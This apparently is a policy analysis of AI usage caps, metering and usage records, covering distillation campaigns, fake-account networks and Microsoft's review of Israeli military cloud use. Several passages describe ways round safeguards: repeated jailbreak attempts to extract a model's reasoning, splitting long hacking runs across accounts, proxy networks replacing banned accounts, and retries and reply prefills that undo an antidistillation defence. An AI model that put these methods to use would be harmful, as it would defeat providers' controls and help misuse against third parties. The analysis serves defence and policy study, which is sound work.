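Published assessments from 2026 still describe chip licences that limit computation as proposals. Ma and Forzani (2026) note in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that hardware enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy ideas without detailed circuit designs. They used a simulation of NVIDIA's A100 to test ways to slow a chip down instead of switching it off. Restricting parts of the simulated chip's memory system reduced performance on typical AI calculations by up to 80%. Such a throttle could give a regulator an option between full use and shutdown, but nobody has yet built it into a chip.

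Some commercial products use a similar principle for billing. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which charges customers to unlock processor features. NVIDIA's software for sharing graphics processors slows down without a licence. Neither product lets a public authority ration AI computation.

The closest US legislation to such a licence, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them illegally. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would take effect up to a year after enactment and would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. The quoted provisions don't limit how much a chip may compute.

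The Semiconductor Industry Association has questioned whether even location tracking is practical, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

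A location check could become a form of licence if chips stopped working without it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes for the next generation of AI chips. It would still not limit how much an approved chip could compute in an approved place.

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House had not yet voted on it.

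## Whether a limit on quantity limits harm

A meter, wherever it sits, can at best guarantee that a customer or a chip stays below a certain number. That number reduces harm only if four premises hold:

1. The harm needs many inferences.
2. The cap binds the actor, and not just one of the actor's accounts.
3. The actor has no adequate substitute for the capped model.
4. Legitimate users lose less from the cap than everyone gains from it.

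An actor who needs few inferences, has many accounts or can switch to another model can get around a usage cap, although doing so may take time and money. Even a cap that nobody can get around may do more harm than good if it stops too much useful work.

### Harms that need many inferences

Distillation requires many queries, because the new model learns from a large number of the old model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

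Some frauds need volume too. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users, an average of roughly 94 per user.

The table shows how long each activity would take a single customer with the biology laboratory's budget of 20,000 inferences a week, if each message or exchange counts as one inference.

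| Activity | Volume | Time needed at 20,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| One answer that helps make a pathogen more dangerous | 1 | Seconds |
| DeepSeek's campaign, disclosed in February 2026 | 150,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| Two weeks of the dating apps | 2.36 million | 2.3 years |
| Moonshot's campaign, disclosed in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.3 years |
| MiniMax's campaign, disclosed in February 2026 | 13 million | 12.5 years |
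| Alibaba's campaign, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 145 years |

Political influence campaigns can fall at either end of this range. One that argues individually with thousands of people needs new text for each of them, as the dating apps did, while one that spreads a single false story needs very little because other people copy it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos. A cap would hardly affect an operation that needs only one short prompt per video.

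Users can also get expert help with little usage. Anthropic found that Claude had drafted an entire grant application for one user in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The research could serve medicine or weapons, and no plausible cap would have interrupted the drafting.

A cap can still matter for a harm that needs one good answer if the answer is hard to get. A model may refuse a dangerous question many times before some wording gets past its safeguards. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

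1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. Anthropic saw one laboratory search this way, sending over 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A budget of 20,000 requests a week would have allowed this search, so a cap meant to stop one like it would have to be much lower.

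### What a larger token budget buys

One attacker with one goal can use tens of millions of tokens on a long hacking task. AISI measured gains from larger token limits on such tasks, and larger limits also help with other work. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two sets of software engineering tasks.

In another study, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range required a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token allowance from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The gains hadn't levelled off at 100 million, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get them.

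Some tasks also appear to require a minimum number of tokens. AISI estimates that a cyber range called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. It found that tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

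These results support the first premise for long hacking tasks, but they don't make a cap easy to set. A coding job of 100 steps can use 5.1 million tokens, so a programmer would pass 30 million after six such jobs. A spending cap would also have to be very low, because each attempt cost less than $60 when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt.

Many short attempts can sometimes replace one long one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Short attempts would use 40 million tokens for each success (2 million ÷ 0.05), and long ones up to 167 million (50 million ÷ 0.3). An attacker who can keep trying would therefore do better with short attempts, even without a cap. On a task like The Last Ones, where short attempts always failed, repeating them would not have helped. McFadyen and colleagues found that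 letting a model submit repeated answers helped on most kinds of task, while the value of parallel attempts varied with the kind of task.

An attacker can also spread one long attempt over several accounts. AISI's agents compressed the record of their work so far to stay within the model's limited working memory. When one account reached its cap, a program could pass a compressed record like this to a new account, where the model could continue.

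### A query budget for distillation

The number of exchanges that distillation needs depends on what the attacker can do with each one. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe an attacker with three quantities:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests the attacker can send to the model.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
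- The interface profile, P, is what the attacker can send and receive. For example, some providers let users write the opening words of a reply, and some return only a summary of the model's reasoning.

The framework separates the number of queries, Q, from the number of prompts, D, because writing a good prompt takes more effort than sending it again. If Q is larger than D, the attacker can repeat a question until the answer is right. If Q is smaller, the attacker has to choose the most useful questions. The framework sets no limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, including deleting bad answers and training the new model, because the provider can't restrict it. It treats quotas and rate limits as limits on Q.

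Libon and colleagues used the framework to retest antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training a copy. Its inventors had assumed that the attacker could ask each question only once. Under that assumption, the defence cut the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the original model's accuracy by 20%.

The new test used the same 5,231 school mathematics problems, but let the attacker send up to four times as many requests and retry a problem after a wrong answer. Two requests per problem were enough to undo almost all of the defence's effect at its three mildest settings. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers, which took no extra requests, had already removed much of the effect. Forcing every reply to begin with the word "First" raised the copy's accuracy by about 5 more percentage points. Anthropic removed that option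 from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which changed P without changing anyone's budget.

Making two requests for each of 5,231 problems takes 10,462 requests, about half of the biology laboratory's weekly allowance. The copy in this experiment was a small model learning one school subject, and copying broad skills such as programming probably takes far more requests. Even so, Anthropic reports, based on its own research, that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

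Libon and colleagues also propose a way to choose a realistic value for Q. A defence that makes answers worse forces honest users to ask again, so the provider has to allow for the extra requests. The "matched-utility budget" gives the attacker the same allowance:

Q = D × average number of requests an honest user needs for a correct answer

If that average were 1.5, Q would be about 7,850. Libon and colleagues estimated that this budget would restore nearly all of the copy's accuracy at the stronger settings. A provider that set its cap high enough for honest users would therefore have given this attacker enough too.

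### One actor with thousands of accounts

A cap on an account limits an actor only if the actor can't open another. Let q be the cap on each account, c the cost of each new identity and B the amount an attacker spends on identities. The attacker can open B/c accounts, so

total use = qB/c

If a host caps each account at 20,000 inferences a week and each identity costs $10, an attacker with $10,000 can open 1,000 accounts and run 20 million inferences a week. If the host halves the cap, the attacker can restore that total by spending another $10,000, while an honest customer with one account loses half its allowance.

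The attacker usually has to pay for each inference as well. If an inference costs p, an identity costs c, and an account lasts one week with a weekly cap of q inferences, the full price of each inference is p + c/q. Suppose p is one cent and c is $10. A cap of 20,000 adds 0.05 cents to the price of each inference, or 5%. A cap of 500 adds two cents, which triples the price. Loose caps therefore add very little to the costs of an attacker with many accounts.

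The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February involved about 24,000 accounts, averaging 670 exchanges each. Later campaigns followed the same pattern. Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) that Anthropic had told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic's count of exchanges for Alibaba had grown to over 151 million, for a period that ended a month later.

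| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 29 million | 25,000 | 1,160 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million in a day | 3,500 | 860 in a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 |
| Moonshot's forwarding of its own customers' requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

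Even at Alibaba's peak, the average account would have used about 6,000 exchanges in a week, well below the laboratory's 20,000. Some accounts were used much more heavily than these averages suggest. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic described as hundreds of accounts, so the accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each.

Banning accounts has a similar effect to capping them, because q becomes the number of exchanges an account completes before the host closes it. Attackers also respond in a similar way. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through networks of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

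### Raising the price of an identity

The formula suggests that a host could do more by raising c than by lowering q. To raise c, it could ask for identity documents or proof that a customer belongs to a real organisation. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. A legal duty to check every customer would raise c further, but honest newcomers would have to go through the check too.

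Resale weakens such checks, because the person who passes them may not be the person who uses the model. The account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A cap on that account would have limited the customers' combined use, but it would have done little to limit any one customer, who could buy from several resellers.

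Stolen credentials let a thief skip the check. In one case, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief inherits the victim's limits, so a key with a $200,000 monthly cap allows far more misuse than one with a $500 cap. The spending limits that customers set to control their bills can therefore also reduce misuse by thieves.

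A usage cap doesn't restrict someone who buys a model's answers from others. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had collected them from apps and services through which ordinary people used Claude. Each of those people may have stayed within their own limit.

The host could instead apply one cap to all the accounts that seem to belong to the same actor. If it identified those accounts perfectly, the attacker's total would fall from qB/c to q. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing revealed that DeepSeek's accounts were connected. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. The proxy services make this harder by mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

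### Switching to another model

An actor who reaches a limit on one model may use another. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the groups it banned increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Stronger safeguards on one model can also push an actor towards another. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

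Limits shared by all the large providers would close that route, but they wouldn't affect open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run without metering. Ansari treats such use as a gap in provider-side controls and cites the argument that restricting only hosted services will leave it ungoverned.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures hacking ability with an index that combines several tests. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* placed the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, a cap on the leading closed models can keep a new level of hacking ability away from an actor for about half a year, until open-weight models catch up. The cap offers no protection against harms that last year's models can already cause.

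The size of the gap also depends on how much computing the actor can afford. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of six to seven months means that leading models can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. In AISI's later tests, leading models completed tasks about seven times as long when given twenty times as many tokens. If open-weight models gained as much, an attacker could make up the difference with roughly four to five times as many tokens. The attacker would probably need more than that, because AISI found that older models gain less from extra tokens than newer ones.

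Distillation affects the third premise as well as the first. If laboratories that publish their models can use it to copy the best closed models, the gap between open and closed models will shrink, and caps on other uses will lose value sooner. A cap that slowed distillation would help preserve that gap.

### How a fixed cap erodes

The same amount of money buys more AI capability each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's work on the cost of reaching a given score on a test. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest capable model fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

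The cost of reaching a given score fell between 7-fold and 19-fold a year, depending on the test. The decline slowed with time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a score was first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more widely. One is 3.23-fold a year for a hard mathematics competition, and another is up to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

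Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline with a different method. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for the quality of each model. Over 2025 and 2026, adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of tests. When Zhu left out tests whose questions might have leaked into models' training data, the annual rate changed by 0.49 log points.

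The table applies both rates to a monthly cap of $500.

| | Prices fall 13-fold a year | Prices fall by 0.73 log points a year |
|---|---|---|
| What $500 buys after one year, valued at the original prices | $6,500 | $1,040 |
| What $500 buys after two years, valued at the original prices | $84,500 | $2,150 |
| Cap that would buy the original amount after two years | $3 | $116 |

Zhu also found that the cost of completing a task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens per task, which outweighed the lower price per token. That finding describes buyers who move to newer models that use more tokens. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of ability can use the cheapest model that has it, so Epoch AI's figure better indicates how quickly a dollar cap stops restraining that attacker.

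Counting tokens instead of dollars removes the effect of prices, but better models still do more with the same number of tokens. In the simulated attack on a company's network, AISI gave every model 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. AISI also estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which implies about a sixfold increase each year.

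A host could test each new model to find the fewest tokens it needs to complete a dangerous reference task, then set the cap just below that number. As models became more efficient, that number would fall, and the cap would interfere with more and more ordinary work.

### What legitimate users lose

Most customers never reach a high cap. It restricts only a small number of heavy users, some of whom do work that reduces harm.

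Security teams are the clearest example of legitimate users whom a cap could hurt. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports an argument that Drew Breunig based on AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. If a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers spend on exploiting them. A cap on each account would then favour attackers, who can buy more accounts, over a company that uses its own name.

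How much a cap hinders defenders depends on the kind of defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs by AI agents and calculated what they would have achieved had they stopped at a lower budget. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending, though by different amounts for different models. On BOTS v1, in which an agent investigates an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better. A cap might therefore hinder investigations after an attack only a little. Searching one's own software for flaws is much closer to what attackers do, so a cap would probably hinder defenders doing this about as much as it hinders attackers.

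Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities need large budgets for the same reason. Running 78 hacking tasks five times each, at AISI's average of $10 an attempt, would cost a university group $3,900 for one model. Under a $500 monthly cap, the work would take eight months, and the model would no longer be the latest by then. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

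One remedy is to exempt users the host has checked. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. But exemptions also attract attackers, and Anthropic reported in February that people most often set up fake accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, which are the kinds of customer a host would most want to exempt.

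The comparison can be written as a condition. If a cap lowers the probability of a harm of size H by Δ, and n legitimate users lose L each, the cap is worthwhile when

Δ × H > n × L

Suppose a cap would cause 10,000 heavy users to each lose work worth $1,000, or $10 million in total. If the cap is meant to prevent a $1 billion harm, it would have to lower the probability of that harm by more than one percentage point to justify the loss. Nobody has measured how much any real cap lowers the probability of harm. Epoch AI's surveys of US adults found no detectable rise in cyber incidents between June and September 2026, after Claude Fable 5 came out. This is weak evidence that the harm to individuals is small so far, and surveys of the public miss most attacks on companies and governments.

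### Raising costs and buying time

The best argument for caps is that they make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice, even though attackers can open more accounts or switch models.

If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, the 3,500 accounts in use at the peak of Alibaba's campaign could have made 350,000 exchanges a day instead of nearly 3 million. At that rate, collecting 151 million exchanges would have taken about 14 months instead of three, and the model being copied would have been more than a year out of date before the data was complete. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate.

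Each extra account gives an attacker another chance to make a mistake. If the host has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting each account, and spotting one exposes the whole network, it will catch an attacker with 100 accounts about 10% of the time and one with 1,000 accounts about 63% of the time. In practice, one discovery rarely exposes everything, as Alibaba's second pool of accounts showed. Early detection is still possible, though, and Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. With lower limits, MiniMax would have collected less before Anthropic detected the campaign.

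A limit of 100 exchanges a day would be too low for many honest customers, since a programming agent can use that many on one job. Hosts can avoid much of this problem by applying the tightest limits only to new accounts with no verified identity and raising them as a customer builds a record. An attacker then has to keep thousands of accounts looking normal for weeks before they become useful, or steal established ones. Both raise c in the formula for total use, while a genuine new customer only has to wait a few weeks or verify their identity.

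## What usage records reveal about downstream use

A host that raises limits for customers with good records has to decide what counts as a good record. Its usage records cover only what passes between the customer and its servers. Downstream use, what a person or system does with a model's outputs after receiving them, happens elsewhere, so the host usually has to infer it.

### From the bill to the world

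The table lists eight kinds of evidence about a customer, from least to most informative. In this example, the biology laboratory again uses a hosted model and runs its full budget of 20,000 inferences a week for four weeks.

| Evidence | What the host might see | What it can infer | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spend | A bill for $400 | The rough scale of use, and whether it is growing | What kind of work the laboratory is doing |
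| Request count | 80,000 requests | How often the laboratory uses the model | How much work each request involved |
| Token counts | 120 million input and 40 million output tokens | The average length of a question and an answer, which suggests a type of work | The subject of the text |
| Timing | A request every 30 seconds, day and night | That a program is probably sending the requests | Why the program is running |
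| Account and location data | A verified university account and a network address in the same city | Who answers for the account, and roughly where requests come from | Who wrote a request and who receives the answer |
| Prompts and outputs | Questions about how a virus enters cells | The subject, and what help the model gave | Whether the reader wants to treat the disease or spread it |
| Tool actions | An order for DNA that the model tried to place | Which steps the model attempted | Whether the DNA arrived and what anyone did with it |
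| Effects in the world | A new vaccine, or an outbreak | What happened | Whether the model contributed |

The order is approximate. For example, a network address in a country that the host doesn't serve may matter more than anything in the prompts.

Total spend is the least specific evidence of how a customer uses a model, since the laboratory's $400 could pay for a few long agent runs or many short questions. A sudden rise in spending still shows that something has changed, which may be enough reason for the host to contact the customer.

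Prompts and outputs are the first direct evidence of subject matter. They are enough on their own to identify harmful use when the output would be harmful in almost anyone's hands, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. But whether most translations, summaries and code are harmful depends on who uses them. A customer can also state a false purpose in the prompt, and the host can't check it from the text alone.

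Tool actions are steps that a model takes through other software, such as sending an email or placing an order. Often the model only outputs a request for the action, and the customer's software carries it out. The model's host sees the request and whatever result the software sends back. If a laboratory's software returns a message that a supplier has accepted a DNA order, the host can't tell from the message whether any supplier received the order.

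A safety limit exists to prevent harmful effects in the world, but investigators may know exactly what happened and have nothing that links it to a model.

### Two customers with identical records

Usage records can fail to show what a model's output will be used for. Suppose an aid agency and a security service each hire a translation firm to put the same 50,000 messages into English, all posted to a public channel by people in a war zone. The agency will use the translations to find people who need medicine, while the security service will use them to choose whom to arrest. Both firms have ordinary verified accounts in the same city. They send the model the same messages with the same instruction at the same times of day, and receive the same translations.

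The host's records for the two firms are identical except for the firms' names, from the total spend to the full text of the prompts and outputs. The host can't learn anything about the client from either name.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the host can learn from such records:

odds of harmful use after seeing the records = odds before × P(records | harmful use) / P(records | harmless use)

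The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing these records if the use is harmful, and the bottom is the probability of seeing them if it is harmless. Both uses produce the same records here, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds that the use is harmful don't change. No analysis of these records can tell the two customers apart, even by a better classifier or a more patient human reader, because the text is the same. The host would need other information, such as the firms' contracts, a complaint or a whistleblower.

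Real customers' usage records rarely match so exactly. The aid agency might go on to ask about drug doses, and the security service might ask for a list of everyone the messages mention. Such requests help the host tell the two uses apart only if they are more common with one use than with the other, and only if the customer sends them to the same host's model.

Translation is a realistic example because Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists it among the AI services the company provides to Israel's defence ministry.

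Request logs also can't show whether separate users pool their answers, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

### Sorting workloads by type

Workload classification means estimating what type of job a customer is running from measurements such as token counts and timing, without reading the content. It works because different types of job produce different patterns in these measurements. A program that sorts short messages may send 20 input tokens for every output token. A model working on hard mathematics may write 30 output tokens for every input token. A translation is roughly as long as the original, although the ratio varies with the languages. A classifier trained on jobs of known type assigns each new job to the type it most resembles.

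If a provider sells transcription and translation as separate products, each customer's bill shows how much of each it bought. A provider of a general-purpose language model meters translation, summarising and programming together, so it has to estimate how much of each a customer does.

Estimates of what an account uses a model for can be wrong when they are based on token counts. Rewriting a report in plainer English produces about one output token per input token, as translation does, so the two can look the same in usage records. An account that runs several kinds of job at once may have averages that match none of them.

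Classification is better suited to rules about the type of computing than to rules about its purpose. Heim and colleagues, for example, wanted compute providers to distinguish training from inference. But if a classifier correctly labelled both translation firms' jobs as translation, the host would still not know which client was making arrests.

A change in the type of work can be a useful warning. If a laboratory's account switched overnight from short biology questions to continuous translation, someone might have stolen its key. The host could ask the laboratory about the change before reading any prompts.

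### One million accounts and 100 abusers

Even a test that separates harmful from harmless use can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive, and its test catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would flag 90 abusive accounts and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
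| Other customers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The test raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to abusers. This happens because the base rate, the share of all accounts that belong to abusers, is only one in 10,000. The other accounts are so numerous that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more alarms than catching most of the abusers.

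If the host revoked access for every flagged account, it would cut off 111 innocent customers for each abuser. If staff instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each flagged account, the work would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year for one person. For half the flagged accounts to belong to abusers, the test would have to flag only about one innocent account in 11,000.

A second test can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 abusers and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent accounts, so 45% of the accounts still flagged would be abusers. But two tests that both rely on token counts won't make independent mistakes, because if one flags an honest translation firm, the other probably will too.

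The host can also start with a group in which abuse is more common. Suppose a credible report points to 1,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to abusers. The original test would correctly flag 45 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the others. A usage record can therefore be quite useful for checking a specific allegation, even if it is almost useless for searching a whole customer base.

Because most alarms are false, the host should ask for proof of identity or temporarily cut the budget before it considers revoking access. Changing the test or the response would not help with the two translation firms, because any test that used only their records would flag both or neither.

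### Customers behind the customer

As with the translation firms, the host's customer is often a reseller or an application, and the people who use the model are that company's customers. Their requests arrive under one account, usually from the company's own servers, so the host can't see who or where they are, or distinguish one person's habits in the combined traffic.

Suppose an app has 40,000 users who each send 50 requests a day, and one of them starts sending 1,000. The app's operator can easily see that this user's activity has risen twentyfold, but the host sees only the app's total. That total rises from 2,000,000 to 2,000,950, or by about 0.05%, which is smaller than normal day-to-day variation.

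The app could attach a random code to each user's requests, which would let the host count use per person without learning any names. This works only if the app assigns the codes honestly. The codes also let the host link all of a user's requests, which unlinkable credits are designed to prevent.

The supply chain for a model can include several companies. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reported that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. A developer can truthfully say this even if the military uses its models every day, because the military's contract and account are with the cloud company.

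Large customers also divide their work among hosts. In a statement about Israel and Gaza, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what happens on the government cloud of Israel's defence ministry, which other companies supply. Each host can have complete records of its own service and still know little about what the customer is doing overall.

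### Records that the host deletes or can't read

A host can analyse only the records it has kept, and it often deletes the most informative ones first, because privacy commitments favour deleting content while accounting requires keeping totals. Suppose it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days and billing totals for seven years. If a journalist reports misuse that ended six months ago, the host can still work out how many tokens the customer bought, but it can no longer read the prompts or outputs.

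A host can compromise by running a test on each prompt, keeping the score and deleting the text. The score records only what that test measured, so an investigator couldn't later test the prompts for something else, such as whether the customer was translating private phone calls.

Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run does, and that the legal rules for it are less developed than the technology. A store of every customer's prompts would also attract thieves and government demands for the data.

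Some services prevent the host from reading prompts. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes one that the AI company Cohere offers in a test version. The customer's software encrypts each request before sending it, and only an enclave on the server can decrypt it. The service keeps no prompts or replies. Cohere says that if a court ordered it to hand over a customer's conversations, it would have no readable text to produce.

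Cohere and the companies that run its infrastructure can still see some things:

- the name of the model, which they need to route the request
- how long replies take and how busy the machines are
- when messages pass and how many bytes they contain

An observer could use these measurements to roughly classify workloads. If a translation firm used the service, the observer could see 50,000 exchanges with requests and replies of similar size and might correctly guess that they were translations, but would not learn what the messages were about.

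Encryption doesn't prevent a host from limiting how much a model is used. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the system, so a host could enforce a budget on requests or bytes without reading their contents. Content filtering would have to happen inside the enclave, in software that the customer had agreed to run.

### Microsoft's review of Israeli military use

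In 2025, Microsoft had to judge a customer's purpose mainly from its own business records. Two press investigations had combined data on the Israeli military's use of Azure with interviews. Mednick and colleagues published the first in February. +972 Magazine published the second, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, in August with the Guardian and the news site Local Call. It concerned Unit 8200, which gathers intelligence from intercepted communications.

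| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| In March 2024, the military used Microsoft and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of October 2023 | Internal company data |
| The data it stored with Microsoft doubled, to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024 | Internal company data |
| It made heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models, though the data did not specify which models | Internal company data |
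| It stored about 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands by July 2025 | Leaked Microsoft documents |
| The stored files included recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls | Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources |
| The military used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza | Three Israeli intelligence sources |

The first four findings measure the quantity or type of service, while the last two came from people. An Israeli intelligence officer also told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its own targeting systems.

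The figures are consistent with the sources' account, but also with others. The Guardian equated the 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, or about 58 megabytes an hour. That conversion works only if the files are audio, and the same number of bytes could hold satellite images or backups of office computers. +972 Magazine also cautioned that nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft.

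Microsoft's spokesperson denied that the company had known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

The first of Microsoft's two reviews, reported in May 2025, relied on documents and interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. This was weak reassurance, because the review didn't cover the ministry's own servers or its other cloud providers.

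After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that Microsoft had used financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and stressed that it had not opened any of the ministry's content. The review found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions.

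Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. IPJC (2026) criticises the company in a shareholder proposal, arguing that a newspaper identified the misuse when Microsoft's own human rights checks had not.

The second review probably succeeded in part because the allegations specified a unit, a type of file and a country, so investigators could check whether the consumption records fitted. Investigators in the first review had to search a large and varied account for any sign of harm. The reviews also differed in other ways that may have affected their results.

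Microsoft never established from its records what the military's files contained or how the military had used the data in operations (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, 2026). It instead gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service. This is a sensible way to act on ambiguous records, since only the customer can explain them, but it works only if the host is willing to withdraw service when the customer gives no convincing explanation.

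Most of Microsoft's planned changes concern information that metering can't provide. The company is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and it has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Its summary also mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider. Microsoft's records would show such a move only as a drop in storage.

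### Claude and the strike on Minab

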